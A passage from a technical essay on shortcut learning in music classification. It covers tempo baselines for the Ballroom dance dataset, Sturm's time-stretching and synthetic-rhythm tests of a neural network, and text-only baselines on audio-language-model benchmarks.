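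An investigator can estimate how much a suspect cue could explain by training a classifier on that cue alone, called a one-cue baseline, and comparing its score with chance. The chance score depends on the measure. Cha cha is the most common of the eight labels, so a program that always predicts "cha cha" is right for 111 of the 698 recordings, or 15.9%. Its mean recall is only 12.5%, because its recall is 100% for cha cha and 0% for the other seven dances.

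Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*, gave a classifier only the tempo listed on the website. This nearest-neighbour classifier gave each test recording the label of the training recording with the closest tempo. They trained it on 90% of the collection, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of ten runs. It was right 82.3% of the time, with no information about where the notes fall within the bar.

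They also trained a decision tree, which sorts recordings by a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case all about whether the tempo was above some threshold. To keep the tree small, they required at least 20 recordings in each final group. The tree had nine final groups and an accuracy of 78.6%.

| Tempo (BPM) | The tree's answer |
|---|---|
| Below 91 | Waltz |
| 96–102 | Samba |
| 102–104 | Rumba |
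| 104–124 | Cha cha |
| 124–141 | Tango |
| 141–176 | Jive |
| 176–180 | Viennese waltz |
| Above 180 | Quickstep |

The published list omits 91 to 96 BPM, which is presumably rumba's second group, since Gouyon and colleagues write that rumba has two.

The tree labels any recording at 130 BPM a tango and any recording at 85 BPM a waltz. It makes mistakes where the tempo ranges in the competition rules overlap. For example, the rules allow a cha cha at 126 BPM, but the tree labels it a tango. Rumba and samba are the other pair that Gouyon and colleagues found hard to separate. With tempo alone, 17 of the 97 rumbas in their count were labeled sambas.

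A system that works from audio has to compute the tempo from the recording. When Gouyon and colleagues replaced the listed tempos with tempos computed by a program called BeatRoot, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 51.7%. With a cruder program it fell to 41.2%. Both programs often reported half or twice the right tempo, a mistake people also make when they tap along to music. If a program reports 208 BPM for a rumba at 104, the rumba's tempo falls among those of the quicksteps. If it reports 102 BPM for a quickstep at 204, the quickstep's tempo falls on the border between samba and rumba. With the computed tempos, the decision trees needed 13 to 17 groups, because each dance now appeared at several tempos.

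The 51.7% reflects BeatRoot's errors as well as the link between tempo and label, so another system that works from audio might predict more of the labels from tempo if it can avoid those errors. *Tango or Waltz?* describes a program that first recognises the dance from rhythmic features, then uses that dance's typical tempos to choose between, say, 104 and 208 BPM. A low one-cue baseline can mean that the cue is weak or that the investigator has measured a strong cue badly.

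Sturm tested what would happen if a system could resolve this ambiguity, using seven labels, with the two kinds of waltz merged, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that received only tempo. At first the classifier confused dances with similar tempos. Sturm then doubled the tempos of the cha chas, rumbas and slow waltzes, halved those of the jives, quicksteps and sambas, and left the tangos and Viennese waltzes unchanged. If the recordings follow the competition rules, this moves rumba to 200–216 BPM and samba to 50–52, and separates cha cha, at 240–256, from tango, at 124–132. The classifier then got about as many labels right as DeSPerF, the neural network Sturm was investigating.

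The second score is not a fair baseline, because the factor applied to each test recording depended on its label, which gave the classifier part of the answer. But it does show that a system could match the neural network's score without recognising any rhythmic patterns, if it had some reliable sign of whether to count at full, half or double speed.

An investigator can run the same kind of test on the concept. Dixon and colleagues classified the recordings by rhythmic pattern alone. To remove the tempo, they described each bar by a fixed number of loudness readings, however long the bar lasted. They then sorted each recording's bars into four groups by similarity and used the average of the largest group as the recording's pattern. Their best classifier for these patterns was 50.1% accurate. Accuracy reached 96% when they added tempo and many other timing features.

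In this collection, as in the invented example of rumbas and jives, tempo therefore predicted the dance much better than the rhythmic patterns that researchers could extract in 2004. Better measurements of rhythm would probably raise the 50.1% figure. Many waltzes lack strong percussion, which made their bars hard to find, and the first 30 seconds of a track may be an introduction in a different style.

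Given these baselines, a new system that scores 80% on the collection could be using tempo alone. One that scores 95% must be using something besides the listed tempo, but that could be instruments or metre rather than the full rhythmic pattern.

### Is tempo a legitimate cue?

Dixon and colleagues call tempo one of the most important features for determining the genre of dance music, and Gouyon and colleagues also find it very relevant. If so, a system that relies on tempo may have learned something true about ballroom dancing. The two kinds of waltz are the clearest case, because they have the same metre, often share rhythmic patterns and instruments, and differ mainly in speed. When Dixon and colleagues classified by rhythmic pattern alone, their program labelled 30 of the 65 Viennese waltzes as slow waltzes and only 23 correctly.

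Sturm gives four replies to the claim that a system may as well use tempo. One is that researchers in practice treat tempo and rhythm as separate properties, as Dixon and colleagues themselves did when they made their patterns independent of tempo. This reply answers the claim that tempo is part of a rhythmic pattern, but not the claim that it is part of a dance.

Sturm also argues that the competition rules determine which music is eligible for a contest, not which style a piece belongs to. Several recordings in the collection break the rules and still have the label. Tempo therefore does not define the dances, though it could still be good evidence for them. It is uncertain how good that evidence is outside competitions, because the rules do not come from surveys of how musicians play. Gouyon and Dixon admit that their assumption of a limited tempo range for each dance is arguable. They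 defend it with instructional books and a study of more than 90,000 pieces, in which styles such as trance and house had different typical tempos. Those styles are not ballroom dances, so the study supports the general assumption more than the particular ranges.

Sturm also objects that the appeal to dance genre changes the goal after the fact, since the original task was to learn repetitive rhythmic patterns. The history is less clear, because researchers used the collection for both purposes almost from the start. Gouyon and colleagues had already used the same 698 recordings to test which descriptors help to classify genre, and tempo was one of those tested. Dixon and colleagues cite that work, and they judged their own patterns by how well the patterns predicted genre.

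Finally, Sturm points out that a system that relies on tempo, even if it scores highly, is of little use to someone who wants to find or compose music with a particular rhythmic pattern. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to people with that need.

The disagreement is largely about what the system is for. Suppose someone slows a cha cha from 128 BPM to 104. A competition organiser can no longer use it as a cha cha, so a system that selects music for the organiser may reasonably change its answer. A scholar searching for cha cha patterns wants the answer to stay the same, because the pattern has not changed. A dance teacher who plays slow versions for beginners also wants it to stay the same, even though the teacher uses the label to mean a dance rather than a pattern. Whoever tests a classifier should state its intended use before seeing the results, since otherwise almost any behaviour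 could pass as correct.

The intended use can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Sturm imagines one that truly recognises the rhythm of a waltz but cannot tell the other dances apart. With seven labels, it identifies every waltz, a recall of 1, and guesses among the six remaining labels for everything else, a recall of 1/6 for each. Its mean recall is

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7 ≈ 28.6%.

Guessing every label would give 1/7, or 14.3%. Sturm's test set had 52 waltzes among 206 recordings, so the system's ordinary accuracy would be (52 + 154/6)/206, or about 38%. Classifiers that use only tempo can score far higher, so a researcher who compared scores would reject the one system that recognises any rhythm. Because the waltzes are the only recordings in triple metre, a system that detects only groups of three beats could also score 28.6%.

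### Questions about music, answered without the music

If a task's input has several parts, an investigator can make a similar baseline by withholding a part that the task should require, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they hid the first sentence of each pair. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) applied this test to MuChoMusic, a benchmark for language models that accept audio. Each item pairs a piece of music with a written question that has four possible answers, so chance is 25%. The researchers gave only the questions to 11 language models that accept only text. The models often declined to answer because they could not hear anything, so the researchers changed the instructions to demand a guess. Eight of the models then scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. OpenMU, a model that accepts audio, had a lower published score than the text-only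 model its developers built it from.

Zang and colleagues think that many of the correct guesses have two sources. The benchmark's makers deliberately included wrong options that fit the music but not the question, and a text-only model can often eliminate these. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about what different kinds of music usually contain. For example, one question was which instrument begins the piece, and the options were a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. The text-only model Llama 3.1 70B excluded the tune because it is not an instrument, reasoned that guitars often open songs, and correctly chose the guitar.

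To find out whether models that receive audio also depend on such guesses, Zang and colleagues replaced the music with random noise and retested several of them. On MuChoMusic, one model improved, while the others' accuracy fell only slightly or moderately and stayed well above chance. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) instead substitutes an unrelated recording from the same dataset, because noise is unlike a model's usual input and may cause odd behaviour. The paper studies MusicQA, where models answer in their own words and a program compares the wording with a reference answer, and finds that the resulting scores could not distinguish the models' abilities at all.

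To make guessing harder, Zang and colleagues wrote new wrong options for MuChoMusic with the help of a language model. For each question, they measured the share of a text-only model's probability that went to the wrong options. This share is 0.6 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, and 0.75 if it gives four options equal probability. They generated many candidates and kept those that raised the share most. The average share rose from 0.427 to 0.861, and both text-only models and audio models given noise scored close to chance on the new version.

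However, an average of 0.861 is above 0.75, so the text-only model now tends to rate the right answer as less likely than the wrong ones. A system that chose the least plausible option might therefore beat chance without using the audio. New options also can't fix a bad question. For two MuChoMusic questions, the correct answer was "Not specified in the description", although the models receive no description.

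The order of the options can also affect the result. *HumMusQA* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions written by people and includes a text-only test. The paper runs every question four times with the options in random order, because earlier studies had found that an answer's position can strongly influence what a model chooses.

A baseline far below chance also needs an explanation. *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026) introduces questions that compare two pieces of music. On a sample of 500, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.9% given only each piece's genre, speed and singer's gender, and 65.6% given written descriptions of the music. Random answers scored 34.3%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the questions require genuine understanding of music. But with the basic facts alone, the model was right on 16.3% of the yes-or-no questions, against 44.0% for random answers. A model that knows nothing useful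 but always answers should do about as well as random guessing. GPT-4o-mini may have often declined to answer, as the text-only models did on MuChoMusic before the instructions changed. If so, the 12.9% is weak evidence of how well a model could guess from those facts.

In November 2026, Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, reported the same kind of baseline for newer models. Their benchmark has 250 questions about short piano passages, each with four options. They too had looked for wrong options that would tempt a model without access to the music. Even so, models scored between 41.2% and 63.6% with no music at all. Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that some cues crept in when a person made the final choice of options. They therefore compared each model with its own score without music, as in these examples:

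| Model | No music | With the recording | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63.6% | 80.4% | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0% | 63.2% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.0% | 66.8% | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.8% | 45.2% | 0.4 |
| Inkling (small) | 51.6% | 50.4% | −1.2 |

With the recording, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus, but it gained less than half as much from the music. Gemini 3.7 Flash had less room to improve because it started at 62.0%, yet it also gained a smaller share of the points still available (13%, compared with 23% for Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus). The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, because a score near 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

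A small gain could also mean that the music does not contain the answers. Bradshaw and colleagues checked this by giving models a written list of the notes instead of the sound. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 90.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which they did not test with audio, rose from 56.8% without music to 93.2%. Most of the questions can therefore be answered from the notes, and Gemini 3.7 Flash probably gained little from the recording because it had difficulty extracting the notes from sound.

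## Alter the tempo and hold the rhythm fixed

A one-cue baseline shows that a system could label much of the Ballroom collection by tempo, but not whether a particular system relies on tempo. Sturm tested this on a trained neural network by changing the tempo of its test recordings without changing their rhythmic patterns. He could change most of the network's labels by speeding up or slowing down the music by a few per cent.

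### How DeSPerF-BALLROOM works

The network's design follows a method by Aggelos Pikrakis. Systems using this method achieved the highest accuracy, 77.6%, at labelling Latin music by genre in the 2013 MIREX, an annual evaluation of music-analysis programs. The method is called DeSPerF because it combines deep learning with "spectral periodicity features". The dataset for the MIREX task is not public, so Sturm trained a system of the same design on Ballroom and called it DeSPerF-BALLROOM. Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis had already examined a system of this kind on Ballroom in *A closer look at deep learning neural networks* (2014).

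The system first turns the sound into a description of how it repeats. It cuts each recording into overlapping ten-second segments that start one second apart, so a 30-second excerpt yields 21 of them. Every 5 milliseconds within a segment, it summarises 100 milliseconds of sound in 13 numbers, which describe the balance of energy between low and high frequencies. It then compares this series with a copy of itself delayed by 5 milliseconds, then by 10, and so on up to 4 seconds, which makes 800 delays. For a delay of *l* steps, the difference is

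*d*(*l*) = ‖*A* − *B*‖ / *n*,

where *A* is the series without its last *l* entries, *B* is the series without its first *l* entries, *n* is the number of entries left in each, and the bars stand for ordinary distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). If the music repeats after a certain delay, *A* and *B* nearly match and *d* dips. A final step turns the dips into peaks and rescales the curve to lie between 0 and 1.

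In a waltz at 180 BPM, for example, a beat lasts a third of a second and a bar lasts one second. The curves Sturm computed from one such recording peak about every 0.33 seconds, and their highest peaks are about one second apart.

The neural network takes the 800 values as input and returns a probability for each label. It has six layers and about 2.2 million weights. It is probably larger than necessary, since Sturm could disable half of the 500 units in the first layer without changing the results. The system picks the most probable label for each segment and gives the whole recording the label it picked most often.

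Sturm merged the two kinds of waltz, which left seven labels, and trained the system on 492 recordings. The system labelled 190 of the other 206 correctly, or 92%, compared with the 14.3% expected from guessing.

The system must be getting this score from timing, because its features leave out the information it would need to use other cues. Thirteen numbers cannot capture any detail of the spectrum narrower than about 11 semitones, nearly an octave, so the system cannot use melody or harmony. It cannot recognise instruments either, because the difference *d* measures how much the sound changes but not at which frequencies. The features also leave out everything below 110 Hz and above 4.4 kHz, where bass drums and cymbals can have most of their energy. Timing includes both tempo and rhythmic pattern, so the system could be using either or both.

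The features also represent long patterns poorly. Sturm calculates that the curve can describe a one-bar pattern only if the bar fits twice into 4 seconds. With four beats to the bar, this requires a tempo above 120 BPM, and rumbas are slower than that. Many of the cha chas have a two-bar pattern, which would require a tempo above 240 BPM, but a typical cha cha is only 124 BPM.

In this design, the curve depends on tempo. If a recording becomes 5% longer, a peak at a delay of 0.5 seconds moves 5 inputs along, to 0.525 seconds, and a peak at 3.8 seconds moves 38 inputs along, to 3.99 seconds. The network receives each delay as a separate input, so it would have to learn from its training examples that the original and stretched curves show the same pattern. But Ballroom contains few recordings far from the usual tempo of their dance.

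### Stretching each recording until its label changes

Time-stretching software changes a recording's tempo without changing its pitch or rhythmic pattern, whereas slowing down a tape also lowers the pitch. A stretch factor of *s* multiplies the recording's length by *s* and divides its tempo by *s*, so a cha cha at 126 BPM plays at 120 BPM with a factor of 1.05 and at 132.6 BPM with a factor of 0.95.

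Sturm looked for the smallest changes in tempo that would bring the system's score down to chance or up to 100%. To lower the score ("deflation"), he stretched or shortened each correctly labelled recording by 1%, then 2%, and so on until the system labelled it wrongly. To raise the score ("inflation"), he altered each of the 16 wrongly labelled recordings in the same steps until the system labelled it correctly.

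Changes of at most 6%, or less than 2 seconds in a 30-second excerpt, were enough for both. Sturm then repeated the two procedures with pitch, raising or lowering all the notes without changing their timing. Even changes of 16%, about two and a half semitones, had little effect on the score, as he had expected from the design of the features.

The direction of the changes also suggests that the system relies on tempo. The 16 recordings that the system first labelled wrongly were labelled correctly as their tempos moved towards the median for their dance. In deflation, the tempos moved away from the median. The tempos of 12 of the cha chas rose by an average of only 3.7 BPM, which put them near the upper limit for cha cha in the competition rules. The system then labelled most of them as tangos, the next fastest dance.

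This is strong evidence that the system's labels depend on tempo, or on something that changes with it. It is weaker evidence about how often the system would fail on music that was slightly fast or slow, because the procedure chose the most damaging stretch for each recording. Such a search can make even a fairly reliable system look bad. Suppose a system made random mistakes on 10% of recordings, whatever the tempo. With changes of up to 6% in either direction, deflation can try 12 altered versions of each recording. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one among the 12 would be

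1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Deflation would therefore turn most of the correct labels into wrong ones, although the system was 90% accurate at every stretch. Inflation has the same weakness, because a program that guessed among seven labels would find the right one within 12 attempts 84% of the time.

The pitch test makes this explanation unlikely for DeSPerF-BALLROOM. The search could try 32 versions of each recording, with pitch changes of up to 16% in either direction, but it had little effect. Random mistakes would have produced a bigger drop with pitch than with tempo. The pitch test is also evidence against the idea that any processing of the sound would have caused errors, although stretching and pitch-shifting may leave different artefacts.

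### Several dances at one tempo

Deflation shows that tempo affects DeSPerF-BALLROOM's labels, but not how the system uses tempo. The system might have learned each dance's rhythmic pattern at its usual speed, and would fail when the pattern was played faster or slower. That would still be a fault in a system meant to recognise rhythm, but a different one from labelling by tempo alone.

A later experiment helps separate the two. Sturm had already tested the system on artificial sounds and found that its labels depended mainly on how fast the sounds came. He therefore predicted that he could get the label "Tango" for any recording by stretching it to 130 BPM. He stretched the test recordings to a wide range of tempos and looked for tempos at which the system gave them all the same label. He found no tempo that worked for every dance, but in some narrow ranges every test recording of two or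 three dances got the same label.

| Tempo after stretching (BPM) | Dances | Test recordings | Label for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Cha cha, rumba, tango | 87 | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Cha cha, jive, tango | 76 | Tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Cha cha, rumba | 62 | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Cha cha, jive | 51 | Samba |
| 155.75–157 | Cha cha, tango | 58 | Waltz |
| 229–232 | Jive, quickstep | 42 | Cha cha |

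Sturm could make the system label every cha cha in the test set as a rumba, a tango, a waltz or a samba by changing only the tempo. He took this as strong evidence that the system's success with cha chas does not come from recognising their characteristic rhythms.

The jives slowed to about 130 BPM are stronger evidence than the cha chas. Sturm had noticed that the typical one-bar pattern of the cha cha also occurs in many of the tangos, which differ from the cha chas mainly in their instruments, accents and syncopation. A system that recognised only this pattern might therefore confuse the two dances at the same tempo. Jives have swung notes, and a typical jive at 172 BPM has to be stretched by about a third to reach 130. The system labelled all 18 jives as tangos, as it did the real tangos. A system that had stored a tango pattern at tango speed should have rejected at least some of the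 jives.

Contrary to the simple form of the prediction, however, rumbas, sambas, quicksteps and waltzes did not all become tangos at 130 BPM, so something besides tempo affects the label. Most of the table would fit a system that measures tempo but can be wrong by a factor of two. For example, 230 BPM is twice 115, which is within the range of the collection's cha chas. The waltz label at about 140 BPM does not fit, because no waltz in the collection has that tempo, or half or double it. Sturm therefore concludes only that the system exploits some cue closely related to tempo.

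The result also casts doubt on other systems tested on Ballroom. Sturm counted 20 publications that judged systems by how many of its labels they reproduced, and the best accuracies he lists range from 66.9% to 96.1%. These scores cannot show which systems depend on tempo.

### Stretching every recording equally

To estimate how a system would do on music at a different speed, the experimenter has to stretch every recording by the same factor and measure the system's accuracy. The experimenter can then plot the accuracy for each stretch factor.

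An invented rule shows how far this can differ from deflation. The rule takes the middle of each dance's competition range as its typical tempo, then labels each recording with the dance whose typical tempo is nearest to the recording's. The table shows the rule's answers for a typical recording of each dance.

| Dance | Typical BPM | Factor 0.85 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 1.05 | Factor 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
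| Waltz | 87 | Samba | Waltz | Waltz | Waltz |
| Samba | 102 | Cha cha | Rumba | Samba | Waltz |
| Rumba | 104 | Cha cha | Rumba | Samba | Waltz |
| Cha cha | 124 | Tango | Tango | Cha cha | Rumba |
| Tango | 128 | Jive | Tango | Cha cha | Rumba |
| Jive | 172 | Quickstep | Viennese waltz | Jive | Tango |
| Viennese waltz | 177 | Quickstep | Viennese waltz | Jive | Jive |
| Quickstep | 204 | Quickstep | Quickstep | Quickstep | Viennese waltz |
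| Right answers | | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Without stretching, the rule gets all eight dances right. It gets five right (62.5%) if every recording becomes 5% shorter, or if every recording becomes 5% longer. But an experimenter who chooses the direction separately for each recording can use the same 5% change to reduce the score to two (25%), the waltz and the quickstep. If all the recordings are changed by 15% in the same direction, the rule gets only one right, which is chance level, because most dances have moved into another dance's tempo range.

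Sturm also stretched all 206 test recordings by the same 32 factors, between 0.85 and 1.15. Across all these versions, DeSPerF-BALLROOM correctly labelled 66% of the waltzes, about 47% of the cha chas and less than half of each other dance, so its mean recall was below 52%. It labelled over 20% of the stretched rumbas as waltzes, and a factor of 1.15 slows the median rumba from 100 BPM to 87, the middle of the waltz range. Because Sturm pooled the results for mild and severe stretches, these figures don't show how quickly performance fell as the stretching became more severe.

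Sturm and Flexer plotted that fall for seven simpler classifiers. They divided Ballroom at random into 488 training and 210 test recordings and kept all eight labels. For each recording, they measured every 46 milliseconds how sharply the sound was changing, which mostly marks the beginnings of notes. They computed how closely this series matched a copy of itself delayed by 0.23 to 4.14 seconds, then condensed the result into 13 numbers. Two classifiers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each dance, and the other five looked up the most similar training recordings.

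On unaltered recordings, the seven classifiers were between 66.2% and 71.9% accurate. Sturm and Flexer then stretched the whole test set by one factor at a time and plotted each classifier's accuracy against the factor. They drew a horizontal line for chance at about 17%, the average score of random labels plus two standard deviations. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, a shorter version of the same article, reports that all the classifiers fell to a level not significantly different from random within 15% in either direction.

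All seven classifiers lost nearly everything they had gained from training, about what the invented rule would do. A classifier that ignored tempo would have produced a flat line on the graph. If it had used tempo for some dances and another cue for the rest, the line would have dropped at first, then leveled off above chance. Equal changes in length on the horizontal axis are unequal changes in tempo. A factor of 0.85 makes the music 17.6% faster, but a factor of 1.15 makes it only 13% slower.

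The classifiers may have used rhythm even though their scores fell to chance, if they followed tempo whenever the two disagreed, as in the invented example of rumbas and jives. Sturm and Flexer allow for this when they write that the models rely, at best, on at least tempo and rhythm, but they later say that the experiment disproves the claim that rhythm recognition caused the good scores. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the good scores did not come from recognising rhythm independently of tempo.

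They also anticipate the objection that their experiment is out of date because newer datasets are far larger and deep networks have often replaced hand-made features. They reply that neither more data nor a different kind of learning removes the problem by itself. DeSPerF-BALLROOM, a deep network whose labels also depended on tempo, supports the second point.

Stretched recordings made from the original 210 revealed that the classifiers depended on tempo, but new recordings from the same source did not. More than a decade after the original download, other researchers collected 3,484 recordings of the same eight dances from the same website. Sturm and Flexer applied their classifiers to them without retraining, and accuracy was between 62.2% and 68.2%, only a little lower than before. A developer who saw only this result might have taken it as evidence that the classifiers had learned the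 dances' rhythms.

### When tempo does not predict the label

Ballroom is an extreme case because competition rules tie each label to a tempo. MIREX used the Latin Music Dataset for the 2013 contest, and no such rules govern its labels. Two professional teachers of ballroom and Brazilian dance chose its recordings by how people dance to them. The dataset is 4.5 times as large as Ballroom, and its labels do not seem strongly related to tempo.

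Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, rebuilt the winning system with this dataset and altered the tempo of the test recordings. As with Ballroom, changes of at most 6% could greatly lower or raise the system's performance. Because the same small range could do both, they seem to have again chosen the stretch for each recording separately, so the result probably overstates the effect of a uniform change.

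A small change in tempo matters even though tempo is a poor guide to the labels. Sturm and colleagues conclude that the system uses low-level characteristics of the sound that depend on absolute time. It could have learned, for example, that accents in one genre tend to come 0.4 and 0.6 seconds apart. Stretching a recording would change those intervals, even if the genre's recordings had many different tempos. This is plausible because the system's features measure every delay in seconds, not beats. But the experiment did not identify the cue, and Sturm wrote in 2016 that he could not say what it was.

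The Latin result therefore shows that stretching alone can't establish that a system uses tempo as a shortcut. A drop in accuracy shows that the system depends on absolute time, but it could do so in other ways. For Ballroom, there is further evidence that tempo is the cue. Tempo alone predicts the labels well, the altered recordings moved towards or away from the usual tempo of their dance, and recordings of different dances got the same label at the same tempo.

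The contest score was also a doubtful measure of how well the system handled Latin music. *¿El Caballo Viejo?* notes that the organisers had divided the dataset into parts, two of which contained no examples of two of the genres.

### Tempo tests of current models

No published study appears to have repeated the ballroom experiment on current general-purpose models, so it is unknown whether a model that names a dance from a recording would change its answer if the recording were slightly stretched in time. The closest test of these models, from November 2026, uses melodies.

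*Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) tested 21 models that accept audio on eight familiar tunes, such as "Happy Birthday" and "Yankee Doodle", played as plain electronic tones. All the notes in a tune had the same length, so only the order of the pitches identified it, and that order stays the same at any speed.

At an ordinary speed of 320 milliseconds per note, most of the models could name only one of the eight tunes from memory, the same as guessing. Abbood and colleagues therefore included a labelled example of each tune in the prompt. Seven models then did well enough in at least one version of the screening test to go on to the main experiment. In that experiment, the examples stayed at 320 milliseconds per note, while the tune to identify played at one of 14 speeds, from 40 to 3,600 milliseconds per note. It started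 from its third or fourth note, so a model could not simply match the opening.

Average accuracy was highest, at about 50%, when the tune's speed was close to that of the examples, and it fell when the tune was faster or slower. With the original examples, most of the models did best at between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds per note, the range in which the typical listener recognised these tunes in a 1991 experiment. When Abbood and colleagues changed the speed of the examples, the models' best speed moved with it. The models had apparently been matching tunes partly by speed, although speed carried no information about which tune was playing.

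Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, was still about 80% accurate at speeds so slow that most people no longer hear a melody. It may have worked out the notes one by one and compared them, as trained musicians can, but its answers alone don't show whether it did. When the prompt also included the names of the notes in each example tune, Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect even at 3,600 milliseconds per note. The other six models improved too, but their accuracy still fell as the notes got longer.

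The tunes' titles also affected the answers. Several models chose "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" too often. When Abbood and colleagues replaced the titles with codes such as "D4", this bias shrank and the highest average accuracy rose above 60%. A YouTube search found more videos of "Twinkle" than of any other tune in the set, so it may have appeared more often in the models' training data, which the researchers could not check.

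These results do not mean that the models would fail Sturm's test. Most neighbouring speeds in this experiment differed by about 41%, compared with 1% in deflation, and plain tones of equal length are very unlike a dance recording. The errors also had different sources. DeSPerF-BALLROOM learned to depend on tempo from training data in which tempo correlated with the label, whereas these models failed to recognise examples from their own prompt at another speed.

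Other benchmarks test whether audio models can perceive tempo or metre, not whether they rely on tempo to choose a label. *SonicBench* (2026) presents pairs of rhythmic or musical excerpts whose tempos differ by much more than the smallest difference people can notice. *The MUSE Benchmark* (2025) includes a task in which models must tell whether beats come in groups of three, four or five, but Abbood and colleagues point out that it uses a fixed set of sounds and does not vary note length. A model could do well on both and still rely on tempo when it should use rhythm. Another model could fail to compare two tempos when asked, yet label fast and slow versions of the same piece differently.

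The effect of tempo varies among more specialised systems. *Refining music sample identification with a self-supervised graph neural network* (2025) describes a program that searches for the original recording of a sample used in a later track. It performed 16.3 percentage points worse on samples whose length had changed by more than 5% than on those that had changed less. The program relies on the timing between sounds, and the paper attributes the gap to changes in that timing. The comparison is observational. Musicians made the changes for their own purposes, and a musician who stretched a sample heavily may also have altered it in other ways.

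A detector of AI-generated music was more robust. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) reports that the detector, trained only on unaltered tracks, kept an AUC above 0.93 on every dataset tested when the playback speed changed. A system that takes audio as input is therefore not necessarily fragile to changes in speed.

In music generation, a change of tempo in the input should sometimes change the output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) examines two systems, MixAudio and ACE, that generate one instrument's part from two inputs. One input supplies the timbre, and the other supplies the music that the new part has to fit. Changing the tempo of the timbre input by about 10% should not affect the tempo of the new part, and it didn't in 95% of cases for MixAudio and 91% for ACE. The same change to the accompanying music should carry over to the new part, and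 it did in 83% of cases for MixAudio but only 58% for ACE. If the researchers had altered only the timbre input, the two systems would have looked almost equally good.

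## Build test items in which the cues disagree

Sturm's neural network, DeSPerF-BALLROOM, predicts labels that depend on tempo. It could still be recognising rhythm, but only recognise each dance's pattern at the speeds in its training data.

Errors on stretched recordings fit both this reading and reliance on tempo, but the two predict different labels for sounds that no ballroom collection contains. Sturm made two kinds of such sounds. The first kind has the tempo of a jive but not its rhythm, so a system that relies on tempo should label it a jive, and one that recognises the rhythm should not. The second kind sets many different rhythms to one tempo, and a system that relies on tempo should give them all the same label.

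### Noise bursts and random rhythms

For the simplest test, Sturm made 200 recordings, each repeating a 68-millisecond burst of noise at regular intervals. The bursts in a recording are identical, so the recording has a speed but no metre, accents or pattern of long and short notes. The rates run from 50 to 260 bursts per minute in steps of about 0.8%.

The network labelled many of these recordings confidently, and the label depended on the rate. The rates corresponded to the tempos of the dances, allowing for a factor of two. The rates that produced "Jive", "Quickstep" and "Tango" overlapped the usual tempos of these dances, as well as half and double those tempos. The rates that produced "Samba" overlapped the dance's tempo only when it was halved, and those that produced "Cha cha" and "Rumba" only when it was doubled. Sturm had used the same factors for these three dances to help a tempo-only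 classifier tell the labels apart.

The confidence alone means little. The network has to divide a probability of 1 among seven labels, with no option for "none of these", and neural networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data. The agreement with the dances' tempos is better evidence, but it does not rule out the fixed-speed reading. A steady pulse at 172 per minute repeats after 0.35, 0.70 and 1.05 seconds, and so do the beats of a jive at 172 BPM. So, of the patterns the network has stored, a jive pattern could be the closest match to the bursts, even if it is a poor one.

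Sturm then varied the rate while also stressing every second, third or fourth burst, either by giving it four times the amplitude of the others or by filtering the low frequencies out of the others. Using 200 rates for each of these six combinations made 1,200 recordings. Stress on every third burst creates a simple triple metre, which only the waltzes in Ballroom have, so a system that recognised waltzes by their metre should have favoured "Waltz" for the recordings with that stress.

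The network showed no such preference, and at most rates it gave the same label whichever bursts were stressed. It gave some "Waltz" labels at 80 to 90 bursts per minute, the tempo of a slow waltz, where the plain bursts had produced almost none, but triple stress did not explain them. The result is most informative at faster rates, because Sturm calculated that the network's features can describe a three-beat bar only above 90 BPM. The network may therefore have had little access to the metre of a slow waltz.

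The last experiment held the tempo nearly constant and varied the rhythm. Sturm generated 6,020 random two-bar patterns for kick drum, snare, tom and hi-hat, which are typical instruments for a jive. Each instrument had a 25% chance of playing a note in every quarter of a beat, and on average half the notes were stressed. To favour the label "Jive", Sturm used four beats to the bar, put a stressed kick on the first beat of every bar, and kept the tempo between 168 and 176 BPM, the competition range for the dance.

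Sturm examined the 447 patterns that the network labelled with maximum confidence, since these should be the best examples of what it had learned.

| Label | Patterns | Share of the 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Jive | 128 | 29% |
| Waltz | 122 | 27% |
| Tango | 79 | 18% |
| The other four labels | 118 | 26% |

All 122 of the patterns that the classifier confidently labelled as waltzes have four beats to the bar instead of three. Those labelled as jives are doubtful too, because jive notes swing. Many fall roughly two-thirds of the way through a beat, which a grid of quarter beats can only approximate. Sturm found it difficult to hear any resemblance between the patterns and the dances, and had similar results when favouring other labels. This was an informal judgement, without a listening test involving other people.

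However, the network probably does not simply measure tempo, because the labels in these results varied while the tempo hardly did. The arrangement of the notes must therefore affect the labels, perhaps by changing the interval at which the sound repeats most clearly. At 172 BPM, for example, notes that recur every three-quarters of a beat form a pulse of 229 per minute. A network that followed such pulses would give different labels to rhythms at the same tempo without recognising any dance.

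The three experiments make it unlikely that the network recognises the dances' rhythms even at their usual tempos, but they do not identify the cue it uses instead. They also use sounds very unlike dance music, and the network may process these sounds differently from real recordings. A more direct test would play the real rhythm of each dance at the usual tempo of every other dance.

### Crossing two cues

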